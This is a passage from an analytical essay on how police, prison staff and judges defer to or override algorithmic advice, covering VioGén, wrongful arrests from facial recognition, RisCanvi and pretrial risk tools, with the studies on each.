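VioGén's output is formally a risk score, but it works as a recommendation because each level has its own package of protection. Women at the bottom of the scale get follow-up calls and occasional discreet checks. Those higher up may get patrols past their home, a place in a shelter, an alarm button and police tracking of the man's movements. At the extreme level, officers guard them around the clock. The score also goes to the prosecutors and judges who handle the case.

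### An override that only goes up

AlgorithmWatch reports that officers can raise VioGén's score by hand if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The audit organisation Eticas gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and also says officers can increase the score. Eticas reverse-engineered the system from outside after the ministry did not take up its offer of an internal audit. Neither account mentions a power to lower the score, so officers seem able only to raise it.

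This makes the 95% harder to interpret. Suppose an officer handles 100 cases and thinks the score is right in 85, too high in 10 and too low in five. If the officer raises the five low scores, the acceptance rate is 95%, even though the officer changed every score they disagreed with and were allowed to change. Officers can also influence the score before the system produces it. An officer who is worried about a woman can mark a doubtful item as present and accept the higher level that results, which is recorded as agreement. But a one-way override lets officers correct the errors that matter most here, scores that are too low, and they corrected very few scores of any kind.

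Eticas concludes that the decision about protection is "being left to an algorithm". That may well be right, but nobody seems to have recorded what officers thought before they saw the score, so we don't know how often it changed their minds. The figure is also old. Officials repeated it to the New York Times for a 2024 investigation (reprinted in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper), but it may still rest on the 2014 study.

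### The women who had low scores

The Times investigation found that, since 2007, current or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had previously assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose the women's scores, so the reporters turned to a judicial agency's reports from 2010 to 2022, which gave the scores of 98 women whom partners later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk.

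The ministry objected that some of these killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. About 83% of the 92,000 women with active cases in 2024 were rated at little risk. If that share held throughout, the remaining 17% accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, which makes their risk of being killed nearly four times that of the others, despite the extra protection. This ratio is rough, because the 83% is a snapshot of open cases from a different period. So the score does help identify women at greater risk. But because most women get low scores, more killings can occur among them than in the smaller group at greater risk.

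In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it, and the neighbours heard her scream. An officer went through the questions with her that night, and VioGén rated her as low risk. She was tired and wanted to get home to her children, according to the police report. The neighbours told the Times that police never interviewed them. Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death. The officer could have overruled the score but had only the same interview to check it against, so any gap in the interview affected both the score and the officer's check on it.

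Another woman, Luz, was repeatedly rated low risk because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to officers she knew. Her rating rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer. Better information changed the rating, and getting it takes time and skill. Seville gets about 20 new cases a day, and in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims.

Judges also see the score and should be a second check. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to court with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the danger properly.

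### The case for the tool

A 2017 study by López Ossorio's team found that VioGén had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who doesn't. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. VioGén's range is respectable for predicting human behaviour, and AlgorithmWatch compares it with cancer screening, where a good test falls between 0.7 and 0.9. Still, in between a fifth and a third of such pairs, the woman who is attacked again had the lower score. Eticas complains that people who helped develop VioGén produced most of the research on it.

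Officials also say that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. This is encouraging, but the comparison has no control group. If more women now report milder incidents, the share would fall even if nobody were safer. The ministry's defence on homicide is stronger. About one in 3,300 women in the system has later been killed, and no questionnaire could pick out many of them without flagging thousands of others.

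VioGén should be compared with an officer working without a score. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on the system, says that investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience, and that the program helps a young officer who sees a victim late at night. Most critics would keep the system but have trained specialists ask the questions.

Spain has changed the score several times. In March 2019 it added a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the level automatically, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2. Police must now enter more information, agencies can share data more easily, and some victims get personalised protection plans, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The software can no longer label anyone as facing no risk,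 which addresses the argument from victims' groups that going to the police is itself dangerous. These changes should improve the advice, but they do little to make officers more likely to question it.

### Why the top match always resembles the culprit

Facial recognition gives police a different kind of advice. A detective has a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the software compares it with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. The software searches for resemblance, so the top result will look like the culprit even when it is someone else. If the culprit isn't in the database, the top result is the innocent person who looks most like him.

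Larger databases contain better lookalikes. The system the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If the software mistook only one stranger in a million for the person in the picture, a search of all 40 million photographs would turn up about 40 strangers.

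Detectives often try to confirm a face search match by putting the photograph in a line-up, among "fillers" who are known to be innocent. In an ordinary line-up of six, police have found the suspect some other way, such as through a tip. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six. After a face search, an innocent suspect is there because he resembles the culprit more than almost anyone else in the database, so a witness with a good memory may pick him nearly every time. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police who do this may effectively trick the witness, knowingly or not.

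The line-up therefore mostly repeats the facial recognition match, although it looks like separate evidence. The same is true when a detective compares the two photographs by eye. Before Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020, a trained examiner had picked him out of hundreds of results. The examiner later described in detail how well his lips and facial hair matched. The order of the results matters too. In a 2012 experiment that the Post cites, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had put the print near the top of its list.

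The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has represented several people whom police arrested after false matches. In a court brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness's line-up identification is inherently suggestive if it rests only on a face search. The judge nevertheless ruled for the police without a trial.

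### Arrests without other evidence

Most American departments that use facial recognition tell officers to treat a match as a lead and look for independent evidence. The Washington Post investigated whether officers do this. It identified 75 departments that use the software, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 of those had too little detail to show whether officers tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one police report, an uncorroborated result was described as a "100% match".

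Nearly two-thirds of the departments (15 of 23) had done this at least once, but that does not mean officers failed to check two-thirds of matches. The sample includes only departments that kept good records and were willing to share them, and the others may be worse.

After a security guard was attacked at a train station near St. Louis, a detective ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through a database of mugshots. Christopher Gatlin was among the results. The guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, looked at six photographs and rejected Gatlin's. He changed his mind after an officer encouraged him to picture the last two men in a stocking cap. That was the only evidence when police filed their complaint, and the detective said in court that he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because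 he had cut off an ankle monitor, and it took him more than two years to clear his name.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Facial recognition software had matched him, with 93% confidence, to a mobile phone photograph of a security screen. That figure measures how similar the software found the two faces, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports, citing Dillon's lawsuit, that the suspect was collecting an order placed in advance, which police could have traced, and that the manager recognised the suspect as a regular. An investigator did search the licence-plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the town, but police arrested him anyway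 and, according to the lawsuit, told the court none of this.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a facial recognition match to link her to a series of bank thefts. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports, citing her lawsuit, that police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that, according to the complaint, West Fargo's policy forbids officers to rely on a match alone. The city of Fargo has acknowledged errors in the investigation. The two departments reached opposite decisions from the same match, so the software result did not determine what police did.

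The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. In June 2026 the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) described Dillon as one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested, and by September Clare Garvie, a lawyer who studies police use of the technology, counted at least 16. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, named 14 people but left out Jason Vernau, who is on the Post's list. The software had identified Vernau correctly, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer, who was cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of the fraud. In another Florida case, a sex offender had used a supermarket manager's photographs on a dating app, and police searched for the face and arrested the manager. Better software would not have prevented either arrest, but a phone call or checking a bank account might have.

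### What police say, and what a court said

Police cite cases that facial recognition software helped to solve, such as identifying people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, where investigators then gathered location data and social media posts. In Britain, the Home Office reported more than 25,000 face searches a month on the national police database. Most of these presumably do not end in a wrongful arrest.

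When an arrest goes wrong, the department that supplied the result tends to blame the officer who used it. The Pinellas sheriff's office, which Dillon is also suing, replied that facial recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that responsibility lies solely with the officer who decided there were grounds for arrest. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes the office calling the affair "a people problem". The office is right that its rules require independent investigation, but it provides searches to hundreds of agencies, and the rules are evidently not enough when the same failure keeps happening.

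Some officials doubt that officers are failing to check face matches properly. The Post found that police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested people in four cases after a face match without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

A later case involving the same department led to the leading ruling on the question. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through recognition software, which returned a mugshot and a Facebook profile in another name, and he concluded that both showed Alain Vizcay Osorio. In his complaint to the court, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the men matched. Osorio was arrested in Florida and spent 15 days in custody.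 He was cleared of all charges after showing that he had been at work in Nebraska, and he then sued.

On 6 November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, gives a fuller account of his reasoning. Meredith reasoned that a detective may not delegate to AI the judgment of whether there is probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. Kilmer had cited a precedent that officers need not verify information they receive, but Meredith answered that failing to verify the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result. He compared unquestioning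 trust in the software to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by, though he said the software was probably more reliable.

Kilmer had also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith denied it for now, reasoning that any reasonable officer would have seen the problem. At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer could still receive immunity if the evidence shows otherwise. The ruling leaves open the harder case of a close lookalike. In the images on file, Osorio's head shape, haircut and complexion differed from those of the man at the bank. If the two had looked alike, Kilmer could have argued more plausibly that his own comparison of the photographs was the corroboration.

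Under a settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up, and Indiana has a similar rule in state law. Under Kentucky's model police policy, published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face matching does not by itself establish probable cause, but Florence already had a similar policy when Kilmer wrote his complaint.

### Live matching against a watchlist

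Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people in a street or doorway and compare each face with a list of people police want to find. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the system usually gives no alert. When it does, a nearby officer can ask the person for identification before doing anything else.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police published an error rate of 0.0009% of faces scanned. For an officer deciding whether to believe an alert, the relevant rate is the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about 4%. That is a good record, but under the state's rules a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

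An officer who can check an alert may still not believe the result. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, got an alert that Jason Killinger was a man it had banned. Killinger showed the police officer a valid driver's licence. Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* reports that the officer rejected it because Killinger's height differed from the licence by a couple of inches. The officer also considered whether an employee of the state's licensing office had helped Killinger get a false document. The officer said he had made arrests on such matches many times, possibly hundreds.

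Accounts differ on how often those earlier alerts were right. The casino's security director testified that about 10% were false, while a former guard put the figure closer to 50% and said that staff joked about it, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. If the director's figure is correct, an officer with 200 such arrests would have seen about 20 false alerts, and he seems to have learned nothing from them.

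### Patrol prediction

Other software predicts where crime will happen and recommends "hot spots" for officers to patrol. By contrast, *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), a study mainly of officials who work with defendants before trial, cites earlier research in which police ignored hot-spot recommendations. Some officers also interfered with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers could not hear their conversations. Interfering with the antennae was more a protest against being watched than a judgment on the predictions, but the motives may overlap, since managers can also use a hot-spot map to check whether officers went where they were sent. Riley's list of reasons why frontline staff resist such systems includes opposition to surveillance and to the loss of skilled work, as well as distrust of the output.

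One reason police accept VioGén scores but ignore patrol maps may be that reassuring advice about an uncommon event usually looks right, while alarming advice usually looks wrong, even if the two are equally well calibrated. Suppose a hot spot has a one in 50 chance of a burglary during a shift, ten times the usual rate. That is an excellent prediction, but an officer who goes there every shift will find nothing 49 times out of 50 and may conclude that the software is useless. By contrast, the ministry says that about 14% of women whom VioGén rates as low risk report being harmed again, so in about six cases out of seven the officer hears of no further harm.

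Effort may also matter. Accepting a VioGén score completes a form, while following a patrol map means driving somewhere, often instead of to an area the officer knows and thinks is more important. These explanations are conjecture, and nobody has tested them on the same officers, but they would account for both deference and resistance without assuming that some police are credulous and others stubborn.

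### The matches nobody hears about

Wrongful arrests become known when somebody sues or a journalist finds the file. A detective who rejects a facial recognition match because the tattoos are wrong usually leaves no record. The match that West Fargo police rejected is known only because Fargo police acted on it. The 16 known wrongful arrests could therefore occur if officers reject 99% of false matches, or if they reject only half but search less often.

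The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain. The Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police to disclose that they had used the software, and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says that some police deliberately avoid making notes of it. A person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never learn how the police identified them. According to a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Britain's policing inspectorate found that forces do not record how they use the technology, and that some officers treat the scores as entirely accurate and make no follow-up inquiries. The summary doesn't include the number of officers who do this.

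A useful log would record every search, including those that led nowhere. Each entry would include the image, the list of candidates, the one the detective chose, the reason for dropping the others, any evidence police gathered before seeking a warrant, and the outcome of the case. VioGén lacks a record of the officer's own estimate. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people should state their decision before they see the program's. That would give Spain its first switch rate, and if officers could mark a score as too high as well as too low, it would also show how much of the 95% is real agreement. For patrol software, it would be enough to compare the recommended places with the cars' recorded locations.

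Logs would still not show whether a discarded match was false, because the detective rarely finds out. Police could test detectives on solved cases in which the culprit's identity is certain. They would remove the culprits from the database, search it using their images, and count how many detectives ask for a warrant against the lookalike at the top of the list.

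## Courts and prisons: whether officials follow the advice, and whether overriding it helps

Catalonia runs its own prisons, where staff use RisCanvi, a risk-rating algorithm that dates from 2009. They keep its rating about as often as Spanish police keep VioGén's. Jordi Camps, who heads the rehabilitation service, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the staff's rating matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

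### What the Catalan figure measures

Psychologists, social workers and other professionals interview prisoners every six months and enter what they find into the RisCanvi program. A short version with 10 items covers everybody, and a full version with 43 items covers violent offenders and anyone the short version flags. The program uses a fixed formula to rate each of five risks as low, medium or high: violent reoffending, reoffending of any kind, violence inside the prison, self-harm, and breaking the terms of temporary leave. About 100 staff members, called validators, then decide whether the rating fits what their colleagues entered. Prisons use the ratings in decisions about leave, transfers and parole. An outside audit estimated that RisCanvi affected about 7,700 people as of 2022 (Euronews, 2024).

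The 95% figure measures agreement with the rating, not with decisions about release. Camps says a low rating doesn't guarantee release and a high one doesn't prevent it, but he gives no figure for how often ratings and release decisions match. As with VioGén, staff supply the inputs, so a validator who accepts a high rating is partly agreeing with the psychologist who filled in the form.

How much the agreement matters depends on how good the ratings are. The figures usually cited come from an official 2014 report, which gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. This means the tool had rated 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. AlgorithmWatch's article mistakenly describes sensitivity as the share of people rated medium or high risk who reoffended, which would make RisCanvi look much better than it is.

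The article also cites a researcher who found that 82% of the medium and high ratings turned out wrong. This figure and a sensitivity of 77% can both be correct if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. For 1,000 prisoners, the numbers would then be roughly as follows.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk | 85 | 383 | 468 |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 507 | 532 |
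| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The tool flagged 468 people, including 85 of the 110 who reoffended, but the other 383 did not reoffend. If validators change at most 5% of ratings, or 50 here, at least 333 of those 383 people keep a rating that turned out too high. A medium rating is not necessarily wrong when the person does not reoffend, though. In the flagged group, 18% reoffended, compared with about 5% of the low-risk group. The ratings therefore do help predict reoffending, and a prison might reasonably be more careful with the flagged group.

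These figures are old, and Eticas notes that they rest on only 410 prisoners who got temporary release in 2010. The department has since revised the tool, partly to reduce false alarms. The department told the Catalan newspaper Ara that an external audit in 2023 found the tool's predictive capacity robust, and government sources put its success rate at 75% to 80% without defining success. Ara's article covered a study of prisoners involved in violent incidents, most of whom RisCanvi had not flagged. The researchers wanted the department to reconsider which risk factors it uses, rather than only lower the cut-off. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a critical outside audit, also found serious problems with the tool's reliability.

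Elsewhere in Spain, prisons use an even older tool to estimate whether a prisoner will abscond from temporary release. According to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), its estimates are right between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the level of risk, and only 62 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the original sample were women. Given these limitations, it would be hard to defend routinely agreeing with the tool.

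Staff in Ontario override their tool more often, but nearly always to raise a person's risk category. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) covers 40,539 people in the Canadian province's corrections system. Staff changed the category in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the changes raised it, so about 5,900 people moved up and fewer than 400 moved down. Either fear of blame or a tool that tends to miss aggravating facts would produce this pattern, and the override rate isn't enough to distinguish between them.

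### Judges who decide differently

New York City's judges disagree with their tool far more often than Catalan validators do with theirs. Before a defendant's first court appearance, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview the person in a holding cell, check their criminal record, and give a score from 0 to 25 for how likely they are to return to court. The tool then recommends release on recognizance (on a promise to come back, with no bail or supervision), recommends against it, or leaves all options open. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's advice with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

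| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges ordered release | Judges followed a release recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. They ordered release on recognizance in 30% of these cases, and nearly all of the other 29% ended in supervised release.

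The tool seems to predict court attendance well. Of the people it recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date, though this figure can't include people whom judges kept in jail, who may have been less likely to attend. New York law says bail decisions must serve to bring the defendant back to court, not to protect the public. But it also requires judges to consider a long list of factors, which since 2022 has included whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues point out that people charged with violent felonies are no more likely to miss court than others. A judge who refuses to release someone accused of a stabbing is therefore probably worried about something the tool doesn't forecast, rather than disputing its forecast.

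The judge may also never have looked at the forecast. The tool's results go to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence, but Goh and colleagues could not find out who read them. The 83% agreement on misdemeanours might also be a coincidence, since most judges would release most of these people anyway. Agreement did vary widely between courthouses. For nonviolent felonies, judges agreed with release recommendations 72% of the time in the Bronx and about 40% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

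Individual judges also differ in how often they follow the advice. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judge's age, previous job and area predicted some of this variation, but half of it remained unexplained by anything the researchers could observe. Judges who usually followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, yet the two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate. If both groups see similar defendants, the stricter judges are detaining many people without improving safety.

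In Pennsylvania, the advice had close to no effect. Since 2020, a state tool has calculated a risk score for people awaiting sentence after a trial or an open plea. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it changed what they did. Others called it "useless" or "a non-thing". Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than the rest, so actual use may be lower. The commission's data also support her account.

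The reasons had little to do with distrust of algorithms. After years of public criticism, the commission had stopped showing judges the score. If the tool rates a defendant as low or high risk, judges now see a small box labeled "Additional Information", which suggests ordering a background report before sentencing. But judges already had habits about when to order these reports, and many found them unhelpful. Several asked Pruss where on the form the box was, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used the tool.

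Judges also had a good reason to reject the advice. A background report can take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant in custody might wait in jail for a report meant to help them avoid jail. One judge refused to keep people in custody for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

### Adding a recommendation to the same score

To test whether advice changes decisions, researchers need cases that differ only in the advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a close match in Kentucky. Judges there already had a low, moderate or high rating of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail (a sum the defendant must post to get out of jail) for people at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same.

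Albright compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. If something else had made all Kentucky judges more lenient that summer, it should have shown up in both groups. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the group with the new recommendation. A narrower comparison, between defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, showed an increase of about 40%.

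The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have been ignoring, so part of the increase could have come from judges reading the prediction for the first time. To measure this, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The size of the jump in decisions at that line, before and after the policy, implied that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After Albright allowed for the other 20%, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to know these were low-risk cases, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

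Albright argues that judges became more lenient because the recommendations shifted some of the blame for bad outcomes. A judge who releases someone without a recommendation is responsible if it goes badly, but if the policy recommended release, whoever wrote the recommendation shares the blame. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges took the recommendation as a sign of what the state now expected of them, and the study doesn't separate the two. The study also assumes that nothing else changed for lower-risk defendants alone, and it doesn't establish whether the extra lenient decisions were good ones. Still, it is strong evidence that turning a score into a recommendation has an effect of its own.

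Two earlier studies that Albright describes support this. In one, US immigration officers released about half as many people after their agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, although the risk predictions changed at the same time. The other found that arithmetic mistakes in calculating the sentence recommended by guidelines affected the sentences judges gave, so the judges were relying to some extent on incorrect advice.

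### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first field trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk assessment. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment.

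The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and randomised cases rather than judges. In the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2024) explains that a computer scored every case, but the judge received the score only if the relevant digit of the case number was even. Clerks number cases in order of arrival, so this was effectively random.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. One judge decided all of them and saw the advice in only half.

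| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool favoured cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool favoured signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All disagreements | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

In the half of cases where the judge did not see the AI's recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them 30% of the time. When the judge did see them, the rate was 24%. Seeing the advice therefore reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, a net reduction of nearly one-fifth. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the judge rejected the AI's recommendations in 30% of cases, but that figure comes from the cases where the judge had not seen them.

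The judge set cash bail for about 25% of defendants in both halves. The advice made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and these changes cancelled out. Comparing only the number of people given cash bail would therefore hide the tool's effect.

It is harder to measure whether the advice improved decisions, because nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues got round this by using the randomisation, which should give both halves the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. If the judge gives more of these people signature bonds in one half, fewer of them are left on unnecessary bail there. So the researchers can calculate the difference in errors between the halves without knowing the total in either. They found no significant difference.

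The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done alone. They could only calculate upper and lower bounds, because the tool never decided a case by itself. It did worse than the judge, mainly by recommending bail for people who didn't need it. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, had the same fault when given the same facts, though this is weak evidence about today's models. Even the best rule they found for when to show the judge the advice would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

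In the final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the advice had a larger effect near the top of the risk scale. When defendants scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, officials gave signature bonds in 58% of cases without the assessment and 45% with it. But 28% of defendants in the half with the assessment were arrested for a new crime, against 27% in the other half. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change either.

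Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest that the tool may have been poor at distinguishing defendants by risk, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. They also suggest that bail may not matter much. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, in which case even perfect advice could have improved few outcomes. The trial tested one fairly weak tool in one county. The lawyers on both sides also saw the assessment, so some of its influence on the judge may have come through them. The trial is good evidence that a tool can change decisions without improving them, but not that all tools do.

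Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with slightly less incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Whether overrides help

The Wisconsin judge did better than the tool, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 54% of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations, or 18% overall. The advice still affected their decisions, since release rates fell by 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes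 from release to detention.

A judge can override a tool because they assess defendants' risk differently, or because they want to release more or fewer people. To measure only skill at judging risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

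The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that defendants got whichever judge was on shift, which is close to random. If a judge had released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true average for all defendants. No judge did, but many came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then repeated the method for defendants below various risk scores, and the estimate for those whom the tool recommended releasing, for example, was 13.8%. Together these estimates show how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed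 at each release rate.

By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than someone who picked the same number of defendants at random, and about 10% did better than the algorithm.

To do worse than random, a judge has to detain people who are safer than those released. The judges' figures imply that this happened overall. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the misconduct rate for all defendants is 14.7%, the 17% they detained would have had a rate of only about 9%. But if the overall rate were one point higher, which is well within the margin of error, the rate for those detained would be about 15%, almost the same as for those released. The 69% has a wide margin of error for the same reason (a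 standard error of 14 points).

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm holds up better. Other ways of extending the line gave similar results, and a version that relied on the line less put the share of such judges at 87% or more. Without extrapolation, though, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%, so the finding depends on the line being roughly right. Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges, since those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

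Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe related work on other data. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They also found that judges tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous, which fits how New York judges handle violent felonies. Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk.

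The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. In Wisconsin the researchers judged the tool by its own recommendations, and it recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for 25%. A stricter adviser will make more unnecessary bail recommendations even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness, so their study is a better test of who predicts risk more accurately, while the Wisconsin trial better shows what would happen if a county adopted the tool as it stands. The tools may also differ in quality, and Wisconsin's result comes from a single judge, who may resemble the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm in the other study.

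### What the better judges did

The judges who beat the algorithm made better use of facts that it leaves out. They overrode it no less often than the other judges did, and for similar-looking defendants. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each judge's decisions from the facts that the algorithm does use. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra facts were helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their models, so the other things they responded to were mostly noise, which is consistent with the argument that discretion adds error.

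Some of that noise is visible in the weaker judges' decisions. They were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, but this did not reduce misconduct. They also set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

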